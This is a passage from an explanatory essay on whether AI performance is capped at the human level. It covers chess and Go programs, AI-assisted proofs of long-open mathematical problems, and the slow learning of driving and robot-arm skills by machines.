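Better methods have mattered at least as much in chess and Go. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 60,000 a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero did far more arithmetic for each position, so the match is evidence that it judged positions better, not that it used less computation overall.

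The program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 ran on 48 of Google's AI chips and had a rating of 3,739. A year later, AlphaGo Zero ran on four chips, had a rating of 5,185 and beat the earlier program 100–0. When AlphaGo Zero chose moves without looking ahead, its rating fell to 3,055. Looking ahead therefore added over 2,000 points, but only because the program had learned which moves were worth examining.

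Even after centuries of study, the best human players were clearly not close to the maximum in these games, which counts against any general rule that performance levels off at the human level. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats chess programs as prime examples of narrow AI, and quotes Bostrom's remark that calculators already outperform us at arithmetic. A program can also practise a game millions of times because the rules are fixed and the winner is clear, whereas most of what people do can't be practised this way. The results are also weak evidence about the physical ceiling, since extra intelligence no longer helps once play is perfect.

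### Proofs of long-open problems

Mathematics is a stronger test because it has no fixed top score. In 2026 an amateur researcher, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, a question about sets of whole numbers that had been open for about 60 years. Nautilus reported that the AI supplied the main logical step and that leading mathematicians checked it. Problem 1196 was one of many decades-old problems that language models solved within a few months.

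Genewein and colleagues list larger results from the same year. OpenAI's system proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also helped prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. A computer has checked that proof.

These proofs are good evidence against a ceiling at the human level, at least in mathematics, because capable people had tried to solve some of the problems for decades. They don't necessarily show that the systems have better ideas than a good mathematician, because a system might succeed by trying thousands of approaches and discarding the failures. This method works especially well in mathematics, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

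The proofs also show only that machines can solve problems at least this hard, not how much harder a problem a future machine could solve. People can follow the finished proofs, so Deutsch could still say that machines have found nothing beyond human understanding.

### Everyday skills that machines learn slowly

Machines are much worse at learning some skills that hardly feel like thinking. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to an estimate from Dwarkesh Podcast, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data to train their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's 16 years of prior experience of the physical world.

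Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. According to the podcast, AI still cannot carry out complex, open-ended tasks with such machines, even after training on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

AI can therefore be better than people at parts of mathematics and worse at physical work that most people learn quickly, so a single "human level" describes its abilities poorly.

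These weaknesses can't be due to a physical limit, because the human brain learns such skills on about 20 watts. The machines must lack a suitable method, the right training or enough computation in the right place.
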